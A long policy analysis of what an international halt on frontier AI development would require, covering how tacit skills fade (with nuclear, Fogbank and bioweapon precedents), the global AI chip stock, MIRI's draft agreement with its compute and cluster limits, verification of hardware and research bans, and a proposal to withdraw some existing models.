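The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996). They argued that if making a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, a long enough gap, perhaps two generations, could partly uninvent nuclear weapons, contrary to the common claim that they cannot be uninvented. Engineers could still build a bomb afterwards, but they would have to reinvent much of it.

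### What bomb designers know

In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. The first plan for the laboratory was for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later its technical staff was about 3,000. Physicists had understood the principle of the bomb from the start, but many of the hardest problems turned out to be practical, such as casting explosives without cracks.

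MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the 1980s designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, which they regarded as approximations. They called a prediction pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured explosive yield. They learned which results to trust from senior colleagues and from nuclear tests. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to master the work. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

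Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress judgement that could be learned only through tests. But neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists, who had more reason to defend the programs, denied the role of judgement.

Other countries' atomic bomb programs provide a different kind of evidence. If written knowledge were enough to build a bomb, a country that had it should have needed much less time than the United States did.

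| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Known help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed diagram and description of the American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Shredded but legible Soviet papers |
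| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |

The Soviet Union got a diagram of the atomic bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for it, but its scientists still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. British veterans of Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory. In 1944 Britain had planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 its programme employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers. Iraq later bought modern equipment and useful software, but it had no bomb by 1991, after some fifteen years of work. It was short of skilled people, and an Israeli air raid had destroyed its reactor.

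These durations are weak evidence of how much missing tacit knowledge delayed each country, because each also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually took far more money and labour than the design. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. But the whole effort, including the factories, took the Soviet Union four years and Britain five, so missing tacit knowledge cannot have delayed them by more than that.

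All the countries in the table also seem to have succeeded in their first test. The notable failures came from Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, whose staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two bombs, in 1953, barely exploded, partly because Livermore tried a new type instead of copying a proven one. Lost skill may therefore make it harder to go beyond what others have done than to repeat it.

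MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to expect too much from uninvention. Later generations would know that a bomb is possible, which would focus their efforts. They could learn some of the skills from the nuclear power industry and from work on conventional explosives. And a crude bomb might need less skill than the sophisticated ones their interviewees designed.

### A design from public sources

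Livermore ran the best-known test of what people can do with written knowledge. In 1964 it asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. A third, Robert Selden, joined them in 1965. None of them had worked on weapons. According to documents on this "Nth Country Experiment" collected by the National Security Archive (2025), they submitted a final design in September 1966 and finished drafting their report that December, after three person-years of work. They chose a Nagasaki-type plutonium bomb. They said they could have designed the simpler Hiroshima type much sooner, but found it less interesting.

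The bomb might not have worked as its designers expected. Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) includes a critique by two Livermore physicists, who thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, concluded that the only evidence of a successful design was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that a senior Livermore researcher had told the designers their bomb would have made a bang "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

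Records released since then strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded. James Frank, the Livermore physicist who edited the report, called the experiment a success in later briefings to officials. A State Department notice described the design as workable, though its yield is still secret.

Even a perfect design would have left most of the work undone. Under the rules, the three physicists could assume they had any material in any shape, which excluded the problems of buying materials and making parts. According to an estimate in an appendix to Frank's report, producing the plutonium would take about $60 million worth of plant and several hundred staff. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the design, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates.

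The experiment therefore contradicts MacKenzie and Spinardi less than it first appears. Able newcomers could design a plausible bomb from library research. But they did not have to manufacture it and could not reliably predict its performance, and the interviewees thought experience mattered most for those tasks.

### When the experts have left

The United States has since had to recover a manufacturing skill of this kind. Fogbank is a classified material used in some American warheads. Workers made it in the 1980s, and in the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed Fogbank again to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles.

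By then, the agency had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, according to a March 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditors. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* recounts that engineers found a tentative method in March 2007, but the material showed problems in the final tests. They had a reliable method in 2008. The difficulties cost $69 million, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late.

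A 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal traced the problem to an impurity in the original ingredients. The finished material needed the impurity, but modern purification removed it. The workers of the 1980s did not know that it mattered, so even careful records would have left it out.

GAO blamed the delay not only on lost knowledge but also on an unrealistic schedule, a dispute over safety rules, and a gap in funding for the pilot plant where engineers could have practised. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. Once the new plant opened in about 2006, engineers recovered the process in roughly two years, much less time than the decade or so in which the skill had faded.

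Biological weapons programmes have often failed, even with written procedures to follow. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that intangible factors, such as how well scientists share what they know, have limited both large state programmes and small groups. Her later book draws on the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and on Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult (Adalja, 2015, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*). Aum had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax bacteria it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 were a harmless vaccine strain and caused no known infections. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk had written procedures for producing anthrax and staff from an older plant, but still needed several years to make a weapon.

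A lack of tacit knowledge does not explain all of these failures either. Reviewers in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, note that the American programme also suffered from poor coordination and low priority. And the need for tacit knowledge does not stop people who already have it. The FBI concluded that a single army scientist with decades of experience sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. At the start of an AI halt, thousands of people would have the relevant skills.

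Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy makes tacit knowledge harder to acquire, because people in a covert programme cannot freely consult others or recruit those who know more. A small group secretly breaking a halt on AI would have the same difficulty, although it could at least ask an AI model.

### What would fade in AI

Much more of the work in AI than in bomb-making consists of software. Engineers still have to build a bomb from its drawings, but the code for a training run can simply be executed, given the data and suitable chips. Livermore's physicists were allowed to assume they could have any material in any shape, which was unrealistic for a bomb but is nearly true of a program. Code, data and weights can also be copied perfectly. A team that found the K2-Horizon release on a disk in 2046 would have its recipe, its training logs and the trained model. The team would need hardware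 that could run the old software, but hardware would have changed little if the halt had also frozen chip development.

Some of the skills engineers learn are still unwritten, such as judging which data will help, working out why a run has become unstable, and keeping thousands of chips working together. *OPT*, Meta's 2022 paper on a model with 175 billion weights, reports that during about two months of training on 992 chips, hardware failures forced staff to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Meta also published the team's logbook, which records many improvised repairs.

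Two years later, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, but only three incidents needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest. By then, much of this skill had moved from engineers into programs that anyone with a copy can run. MacKenzie and Spinardi had pointed out that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge shifts in this way as machines take over tasks.

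AI models make technical knowledge harder to lose. They can explain old code to a newcomer, write new code and run experiments, and OpenAI's agents already handle most of the training-run checks its researchers give them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was sceptical that AI could replace skill, according to George Mason University (2024), because new tools require new expertise. But she was speaking almost three years ago about laboratory biology, where somebody still has to do the physical work, whereas in software an agent can do the work itself.

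The agents still lack judgement about which ideas to pursue and which results to believe, much like the judgement that bomb designers said took ten years to learn. In AI, it would probably fade more than any other skill during a halt. Someone trying to build a better model than any before needs a good deal of it, as Livermore's early failures suggest, but repeating a published recipe takes little.

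AI skills would be easier to relearn than bomb design because feedback is easier to get. Nuclear tests were rare and expensive, and they destroyed the instruments nearest the explosion. A developer can train a small model in a few hours and check the loss at every step. Small runs that need no approval under MIRI's draft could therefore keep people in practice, except at handling faults that appear only on very large clusters.

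### How fast the skill would fade

Nobody has measured how quickly AI skills decay, because the field has never stopped for more than a few weeks. The nearest evidence is from the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Older weapon designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that during it, as senior colleagues left, staff came to trust their calculations too much. When testing resumed, one test showed they had severely underestimated how ageing affected their warheads. People's judgement may therefore weaken within a few years, long before they forget how to do the work.

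The ability to train large models would last longer, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that 10,000 people have the skill when a halt begins, and that a fixed share lose it each year by retiring, changing careers or forgetting. At 10% a year, about 3,500 would still have it after ten years and about 100 after 44. At 20%, about 1,100 would have it after ten years and about 100 after 21. These loss rates are guesses. The threshold of 100 is twice the number of good designers who sustained the American nuclear arsenal in the late 1980s.

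A single country would run short sooner. If it started with 1,000 such people, it would reach 100 after 10 to 22 years at the same rates. Rarer skills would run short even sooner. If only 300 people knew how to keep a training run going on 100,000 chips, fewer than 100 would remain after about five years at the higher rate. These numbers leave out anyone who learned during the halt.

Any estimate of how long lost skill would delay someone breaking the halt is conjecture. After a five-year halt that left chips and AI models in place, it might add a few months to a project to reproduce a known model. After twenty years it might add one or two years, if Fogbank is a fair guide. If governments had destroyed the chips, the violator could relearn much of the lost skill while rebuilding them, so the total delay would be less than the sum of the two. A project to surpass the old frontier would probably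 lose more time, but there is no good basis for saying how much.

Governments could also prevent the loss by paying people to stay in practice. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, but Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that it still archives weapons knowledge and teaches it to new staff. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole system, along with its materials and institutions, so the knowledge can survive as long as the institutions do.

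A government that suspected its rivals of cheating on an AI halt would have good reason to keep a team that knew how to train frontier models. It could do so openly, because any agreement would need inspectors, and inspectors able to recognise a disguised training run would need much the same skills as the people trying to hide one.

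## What dismantling the hardware would take

Most plans for a long halt concentrate on chips because they are easier to find and remove than knowledge. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and pass through very few firms on their way to a data centre. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips come from one generation of its technology, which probably only two or three plants can produce. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. China already makes some notable AI chips through its own supply chain, so foreign governments do not control every source.

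### The world's stock of chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and about 16 million of them were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it grew at that pace through 2026, there are now around 50 million H100-equivalents, about 40 million of them running.

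Because the stock is growing 2.6-fold a year, about 60% of it is less than a year old and 85% is less than two years old. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of a chip at three to six years, although its *AI Chip Sales* notes that the exact figure is controversial. If production stopped now, most of today's chips would reach the end of that span between about 2029 and 2032. Owners often retire working chips because newer ones do the same work more cheaply, so without newer chips, some would stay in use longer. A long halt on production would therefore remove much of the stock without anyone destroying it, but governments could not count on this happening by a particular date.

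Governments could reach most AI hardware through a few owners. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Of the computing power added since 2022, 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. But shutting it all down would affect many users who have nothing to do with frontier training. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used less than a quarter of the chips in operation at the end of 2025.

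Large sites are hard to hide because of the cooling equipment they need. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images, permits and other open sources to catalogue 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Intelligence services could presumably find much of the rest.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has the most detailed plan for controlling this hardware. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body would run inspections and keep records. Other countries would join as members, and only members could own large numbers of AI chips or the equipment to make them.

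The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires written approval for those above 10^22. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would give approval after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list. A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models, to prevent large modifications to published models.

The draft allows clusters of no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside declared and monitored sites. Separate machines count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work together on a task. The limit covers both speed and memory, with total memory capped at 1,280 gigabytes. Eleven H200s, which could hold the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, would be under the speed limit but over the memory limit.

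Each country would have 120 days to find its existing clusters and move them into declared sites. It could use sales records, compulsory reporting, power consumption and interviews with technicians, and foreign inspectors would watch the process. The register of chips would include serial numbers where possible and be updated at least every 90 days. Owners would have to announce transfers 14 days ahead, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

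Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth searching for even if new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of chips. The missing 1.5% of 50 million H100-equivalents would be 750,000, half as many as in the largest data centre. Many would probably be scattered among small owners, but a state hiding its own chips could keep them together.

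Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024 despite American export controls. That was far too few to close the gap with American companies, but during a halt a similar number could be enough for a frontier training run.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and production would stop wherever they could not. The council could also limit total production, so that no country built up a surplus before leaving the agreement. At the sites, inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check whether the chips were training models or only running them. If inspectors could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

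A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. If it resumed forbidden development, other members could impose sanctions, sabotage its systems and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

Finke proposes much easier terms for leaving, with four months' notice and no duty to give up hardware. MIRI's version would make an orderly departure much less dangerous, but a government that wanted to race would have little reason to follow it.

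### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 can perform up to 9.89×10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision, the standard in MIRI's draft. If training achieves 40% of that, 16 H100s perform

16 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3×10^15 FLOP per second

At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 18 days and 10^24 FLOP about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. Either way, the rule on clusters makes it impractical to train a forbidden new model without monitoring. It does much less to prevent forbidden further training of an existing model, because 16 H100s could reach the 10^23 limit in six months, or in ten weeks on Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

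The next table extends the calculation at 40% utilisation to larger hidden clusters. The middle column gives MIRI's judgement of how hard each cluster would be to find. The last column uses the training compute of Grok 4, the model with the largest known training run.

| H100s in the cluster | How hard to find | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Allowed without monitoring | 5 years | 2,500 years |
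| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 10 months | 400 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 4 weeks | 40 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 5 months |

At present, clusters that are hard to find are far too small to train a frontier model from scratch. A thousand hidden H100s could exceed the 10^24 limit within a month, but with today's methods the resulting model would probably be weaker than models anyone can download.

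Better methods would gradually remove this margin. The table below shows how long 16 H100s would need to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today. It uses the two rates of improvement measured at fixed scale and the threefold rate MIRI assumes.

| Years of progress | At 1.6x a year | At 1.9x a year | At 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.1 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
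| 3 | 15 months | 9 months | 10 weeks |
| 5 | 6 months | 11 weeks | 8 days |
| 10 | 17 days | 3 days | 45 minutes |

Larger hidden clusters would benefit in the same way. A thousand chips now need 40 years to match the largest known training run, but after three to eight years of progress they could do it in one year.

Lowering the limits would help only for a while. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible next limit for clusters, but they already expect a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce. The hardware terms could therefore work without the research ban for some years, but not for the decades MIRI has in mind.

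### Three depths of dismantling

MIRI's draft would leave most chips running under supervision. Governments could go further and switch them off, or destroy both the chips and the factories. These options differ mainly in how quickly a government could resume if it openly broke the agreement. The table shows how long it would take to repeat a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP. The last figure comes from MIRI, and the others are rough estimates.

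| State of the hardware | What the government would have to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored and running | Expel the inspectors and start training | 10 days at the largest site |
| Switched off but left in place | Restore power and test the chips | Several weeks |
| Switched off and stored elsewhere | Fit out a data centre | 8 to 10 months, with 100,000 chips |
| Chips destroyed, factories kept | Make new chips and install them | About a year, with 100,000 chips |
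| Chips and factories decommissioned | Rebuild the supply chain | A decade or more |

Repeating an old run would only bring the government back to the frontier. A run ten times as large would take a little over three months at the largest site, and developing a better model would also require experiments and post-training. Existing sites could still support a lot of work. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculated that one Microsoft site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The largest site now has about four times the computing power that one had then.

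China would be slower with its existing hardware. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, so it would need about 20 weeks for the run that the American site could finish in ten days. China might not accept an agreement that left all chips in place, because it would preserve this difference.

Switching chips off but leaving them in place adds little to the breakout time. It mainly helps with detection, because a site that should use no power is much easier to monitor than one that is allowed to do some kinds of work but not others. Switching the chips off would also stop AI agents from using them for research.

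Moving the chips out would gain more time. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre usually needs about 150 days after its roof is finished to install racks, networks and other equipment and start operating. Scher and colleagues also mention keeping important hardware in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. Iran similarly sent enriched uranium to Russia under its nuclear deal. They also suggest building a switch into each country's chips that would let the other country disable them permanently. A government could then wait until a breakout had begun before disabling its rival's hardware.

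Destroying the chips would gain only a few months more than storing them if the factories stayed open. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, more than the largest data centre contains. At that rate, the chips shipped in one week could be used to repeat the largest known training run in about three months. Most of the year given in the table would be spent restarting production, fitting out a building and training the model. This estimate applies only to a government that the factories would supply, which at present describes the United States far better than China.

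### Whether rebuilding would take a decade

MIRI's decade seems hard to reconcile with the speed of recent construction. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company built Colossus, its first large data centre, in 122 days and doubled its size in another 92. Others had told xAI to expect the initial build to take 24 months. That build is probably the four-month project on which Finke bases the notice period. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI converted a closed Electrolux factory, and that comparable clusters took other companies around 15 months. For larger sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power.

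The two figures measure different things. All these builders could buy chips from working factories. Finke's scenario is about a country that already has its chips and only needs somewhere to put them. MIRI describes a country that would also have to recreate the work of TSMC, ASML and the memory makers.

Scher and colleagues offer no calculation to support the figure of a decade. China's experience gives it some support. After four years of American export controls, and despite a strong incentive to build its own supply chain, China still has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, much of it from foreign chips. But Huawei quickly succeeded in getting advanced chips made in China, which suggests that some production could resume sooner. A decade therefore seems plausible for rebuilding something like the present industry, but making a modest number of less efficient chips would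 probably take less time.

A modest number of chips might be enough to repeat the largest known training run. Doing so in one year takes about 40,000 H100s today. It would take 1,600 to 3,800 after five years of progress at the fixed-scale rates, and 65 to 360 after ten. A country that needed so few chips could accept poor ones that used a lot of electricity.

A project that broke the halt might not need a chip factory. If governments missed only 0.1% of the present stock, about 50,000 H100-equivalents would remain. A single project that controlled them all could repeat the largest known training run in under ten months, provided the chips still worked. A breakout time of a decade therefore depends on finding almost every chip. Once the factories had closed, finding the last hidden chips would do more to lengthen the breakout time than making the factories harder to rebuild.

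Closing the factories would also affect much more than AI. Scher and colleagues note that some processes used for AI chips also produce smartphone chips. Governments could instead close only the more specialised steps, such as making high-bandwidth memory and combining it with the processor. This would cost less, but a violator would keep the hardest part of the supply chain, and nobody seems to have estimated how long it would take to replace the rest.

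### What it would cost

Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks was 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. Much of that spending would stop under any of these plans. A site with the computing power of 700,000 H100s cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, replacing the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents in operation would cost about $2 trillion, not including the factories.

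MIRI's version would avoid most of this loss. Owners of large data centres could keep them where they are and earn money by running existing models. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them but could still use them remotely. If the American government took the chips instead, the constitution would require it to compensate their owners.

Scher and colleagues don't think a longer breakout time is clearly worth the loss of all AI chips, because they expect monitoring and a readiness to enforce the agreement to be enough. That expectation is the weakest part of the case for leaving chips in place. Monitoring would reveal an open breakout at once, but if the violator needed only weeks or months, other governments would have little time for sanctions to work and would soon have to choose between bombing the violator's data centres and joining the race.

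An agreement that requires governments to give up less is easier to join, and earlier bans suggest that governments also stay in such agreements longer. But keeping idle or restricted chips gives a government a constant temptation to leave, because it could use them immediately. A government that has destroyed its chips has already taken most of the loss and would get no quick benefit from leaving. Deep dismantling would therefore be harder to agree on but might be easier to maintain, provided that every important country had done it.

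### Whether governments would accept inspectors

Governments may refuse to let rivals into data centres that contain commercial or military secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concedes that monitoring may be politically difficult, and that most technical methods that could make it less intrusive would need years of research. Its main reply is that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once.

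Some methods also reveal little about the work being done. Chips exchange far more data when training a model together than when answering users' questions. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The chips could still run existing models but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment, though better methods of distributed training could make the limit less effective.

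Close monitoring has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to on-site inspections of their missile forces. MIRI's proposal would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. It would also give countries an incentive to join by cutting off access to chips for those that refused.

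The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring, because a camera can show that nobody has opened a container of uranium but not what a running chip is calculating. Secure monitoring devices built into chips could help, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take two to five years to develop. Until then, a government that would not accept inspectors inside a site could switch it off and let them check only that it stayed off. Dismantling more of the hardware would therefore allow less intrusive inspections of known sites, but the search for hidden ones would be just as intrusive.

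MIRI's rules for suspected secret sites have a more serious weakness, because the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. A member could request a short-notice inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council must agree unanimously, and those two countries are its first members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it.

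Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely mainly on their own intelligence services, with help from whistleblowers. These sources might reveal a large secret data centre, but they would be much less reliable at finding a few thousand chips. If one government blocked an inspection, its rival would become more suspicious but would have no proof of a violation, and would have to decide whether to stay in the agreement on that evidence alone.

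## What restricting research and withdrawing models would take

Limits on hardware become less effective if researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. MIRI's draft agreement therefore bans some research as well as large training runs. Another proposal, published in September 2026, would also require destroying some existing models.

### Three reasons to ban research

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons to do it here. One is that methods are steadily improving, which would eventually make dangerous training possible on home computers. They doubt that governments could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

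Sudden inventions are another reason, because one large advance might weaken an agreement without the warning that steady progress would give governments. Scher and colleagues are particularly worried about methods that get much more out of inference or fine-tuning. Anyone with an open model could use such a method at once.

Scher and colleagues' last reason is that AI could advance through something other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks. They mention brain-inspired designs, evolutionary algorithms and older rule-based approaches. They expect that any of these that worked would need far less compute. A cap on training compute would do almost nothing to stop them. But a research ban would also be least effective against these approaches, because Scher and colleagues concede that such a project might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. Nobody has a good estimate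 of how likely such an approach is to succeed.

### What the draft would ban

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- ways to spread a training run over many small sites, which would help violators avoid inspectors
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- better chip designs, since a data centre with more efficient chips uses less power and is easier to hide

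Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. The agreement's technical body could also allow larger training runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing.

That body's Research Controls division would decide which restricted work to ban and which only to monitor. Member governments would have to prevent banned research on their territory, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could redraw the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China accepted it.

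The exact boundary of the restricted research is still undecided, and Scher's later work on verifying a research ban deliberately leaves it open. The boundary is hard to draw because a method that halves the data needed for a drug-discovery model might do the same for a language model. The draft anticipates accidental discoveries and asks each country to set up a secure channel for reporting them. One gap is that the draft's list of approved methods covers only those that change a model's weights, so a better way of prompting an existing model would not need approval. The technical body would have to notice the improvement when it tested models.

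### How inspectors would check

Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do research that is now banned, and the researcher's own government could observe. They would track where these people worked and place auditors inside organisations whose legal work resembled banned research. Under Article X, member countries would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not stop whistleblowers from reporting violations.

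Scher compares 28 possible checks and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. Rewards for whistleblowers might help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report fraud 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But Scher and colleagues note that some governments would see such rewards as paying their citizens to betray them.

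For known organisations, Scher prefers software that reads code and experiment records and reports only possible violations, so that inspectors don't see trade secrets. Inspectors would still need to be sure that the software had read all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked it.

The list of approved methods is useful even against secret projects. A hidden group could develop a new method on a few chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors would monitor most large clusters. If they found an unlisted method in the code for a training run, they could refuse permission and would have evidence of banned research. The list wouldn't help against a violator with a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem for any research ban.

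Governments could start interviews and whistleblower programmes quickly, but most ways of checking what chips are doing need more development. The checks would also have to withstand a determined opponent. Scher and Thiergart assume a state might spend billions of dollars evading them.

Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. A halt would be far more durable if better methods then arrived at a tenth of the old rate. A threefold annual gain would become about 12% a year, and the compute needed would take 42 years to fall a hundredfold, instead of 4.2.

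However, progress may not fall in proportion to effort. Under the earlier square-root formula for research speed, cutting labour to a tenth while leaving experiment compute unchanged would slow progress only to about a third of its former rate, and the hundredfold fall would take 13 years. AI agents could also replace some of the missing labour. The long estimate therefore holds only if experiments are controlled as well as people.

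### What nuclear secrecy achieved

The closest legal precedent for a research ban is American control of nuclear weapons information. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, data on making or using atomic weapons are secret unless the government decides otherwise. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the rule applies from the moment someone has the idea, even if they have never seen a classified document.

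The government has gone to court only once to stop a publication under this rule. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had written from public sources. In *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), a press lawyer pointed out that, under its theory, the government did not have to show that anyone had leaked the information or that officials had ever classified it.

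The judge, Robert Warren, blocked the article. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), he accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. To show how much one idea can matter, he described French physicists of the 1930s who left an elementary step out of their theory of chain reactions, an omission that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

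Warren also compared the consequences of each possible mistake. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war. Proponents of a research ban make much the same argument about superintelligence.

The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. After newspapers published the secret, the government dropped the case and the magazine printed the article that November, as MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts. As a result, no higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule was constitutional.

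The case suggests that a court might uphold a ban on publishing dangerous AI research, at least for a while, but the ban would fail once someone else published the same idea. There was also more left to keep secret in 1979 than there is now. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb then, whereas anyone can now download a complete recipe for a large language model. A similar rule for AI could cover only new discoveries and the methods companies have kept to themselves. Scher thinks guarding those methods would delay violators at first, but warns that such secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to protect.

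Restrictions on teaching would face legal challenges too. In 1996, a law professor sued in *Junger v. Christopher* to stop the government from requiring a licence before he and his students could share information about encryption. An appeals court ruled in 2000 that source code is protected speech. Scher and colleagues cite the encryption controls as a precedent for containing research, but the controls are a better example of how such a policy can collapse.

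### Setting the limit by breakout time

MIRI's draft would leave existing models in use. The September proposal would withdraw some of them, because the best models already speed up the development of their successors. Its author borrows from the 2015 Iran deal, which kept Iran about a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. Governments would permit a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would still need two to three years to build dangerous AI. The author counts AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or if people could use it to carry out biological attacks.

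Two to three years is meant to leave room for error, because the author wants governments to have at least one year to notice a violation and react. The author would accept an estimate of three years that turned out to be one, but an estimate of one year that turned out to be four months would be much worse.

The limit could also change. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, governments might order the best permitted model deleted and go back to the previous one. If someone published a model above the limit, governments would reduce the number of chips any one owner could hold. As a first step, the author would destroy at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

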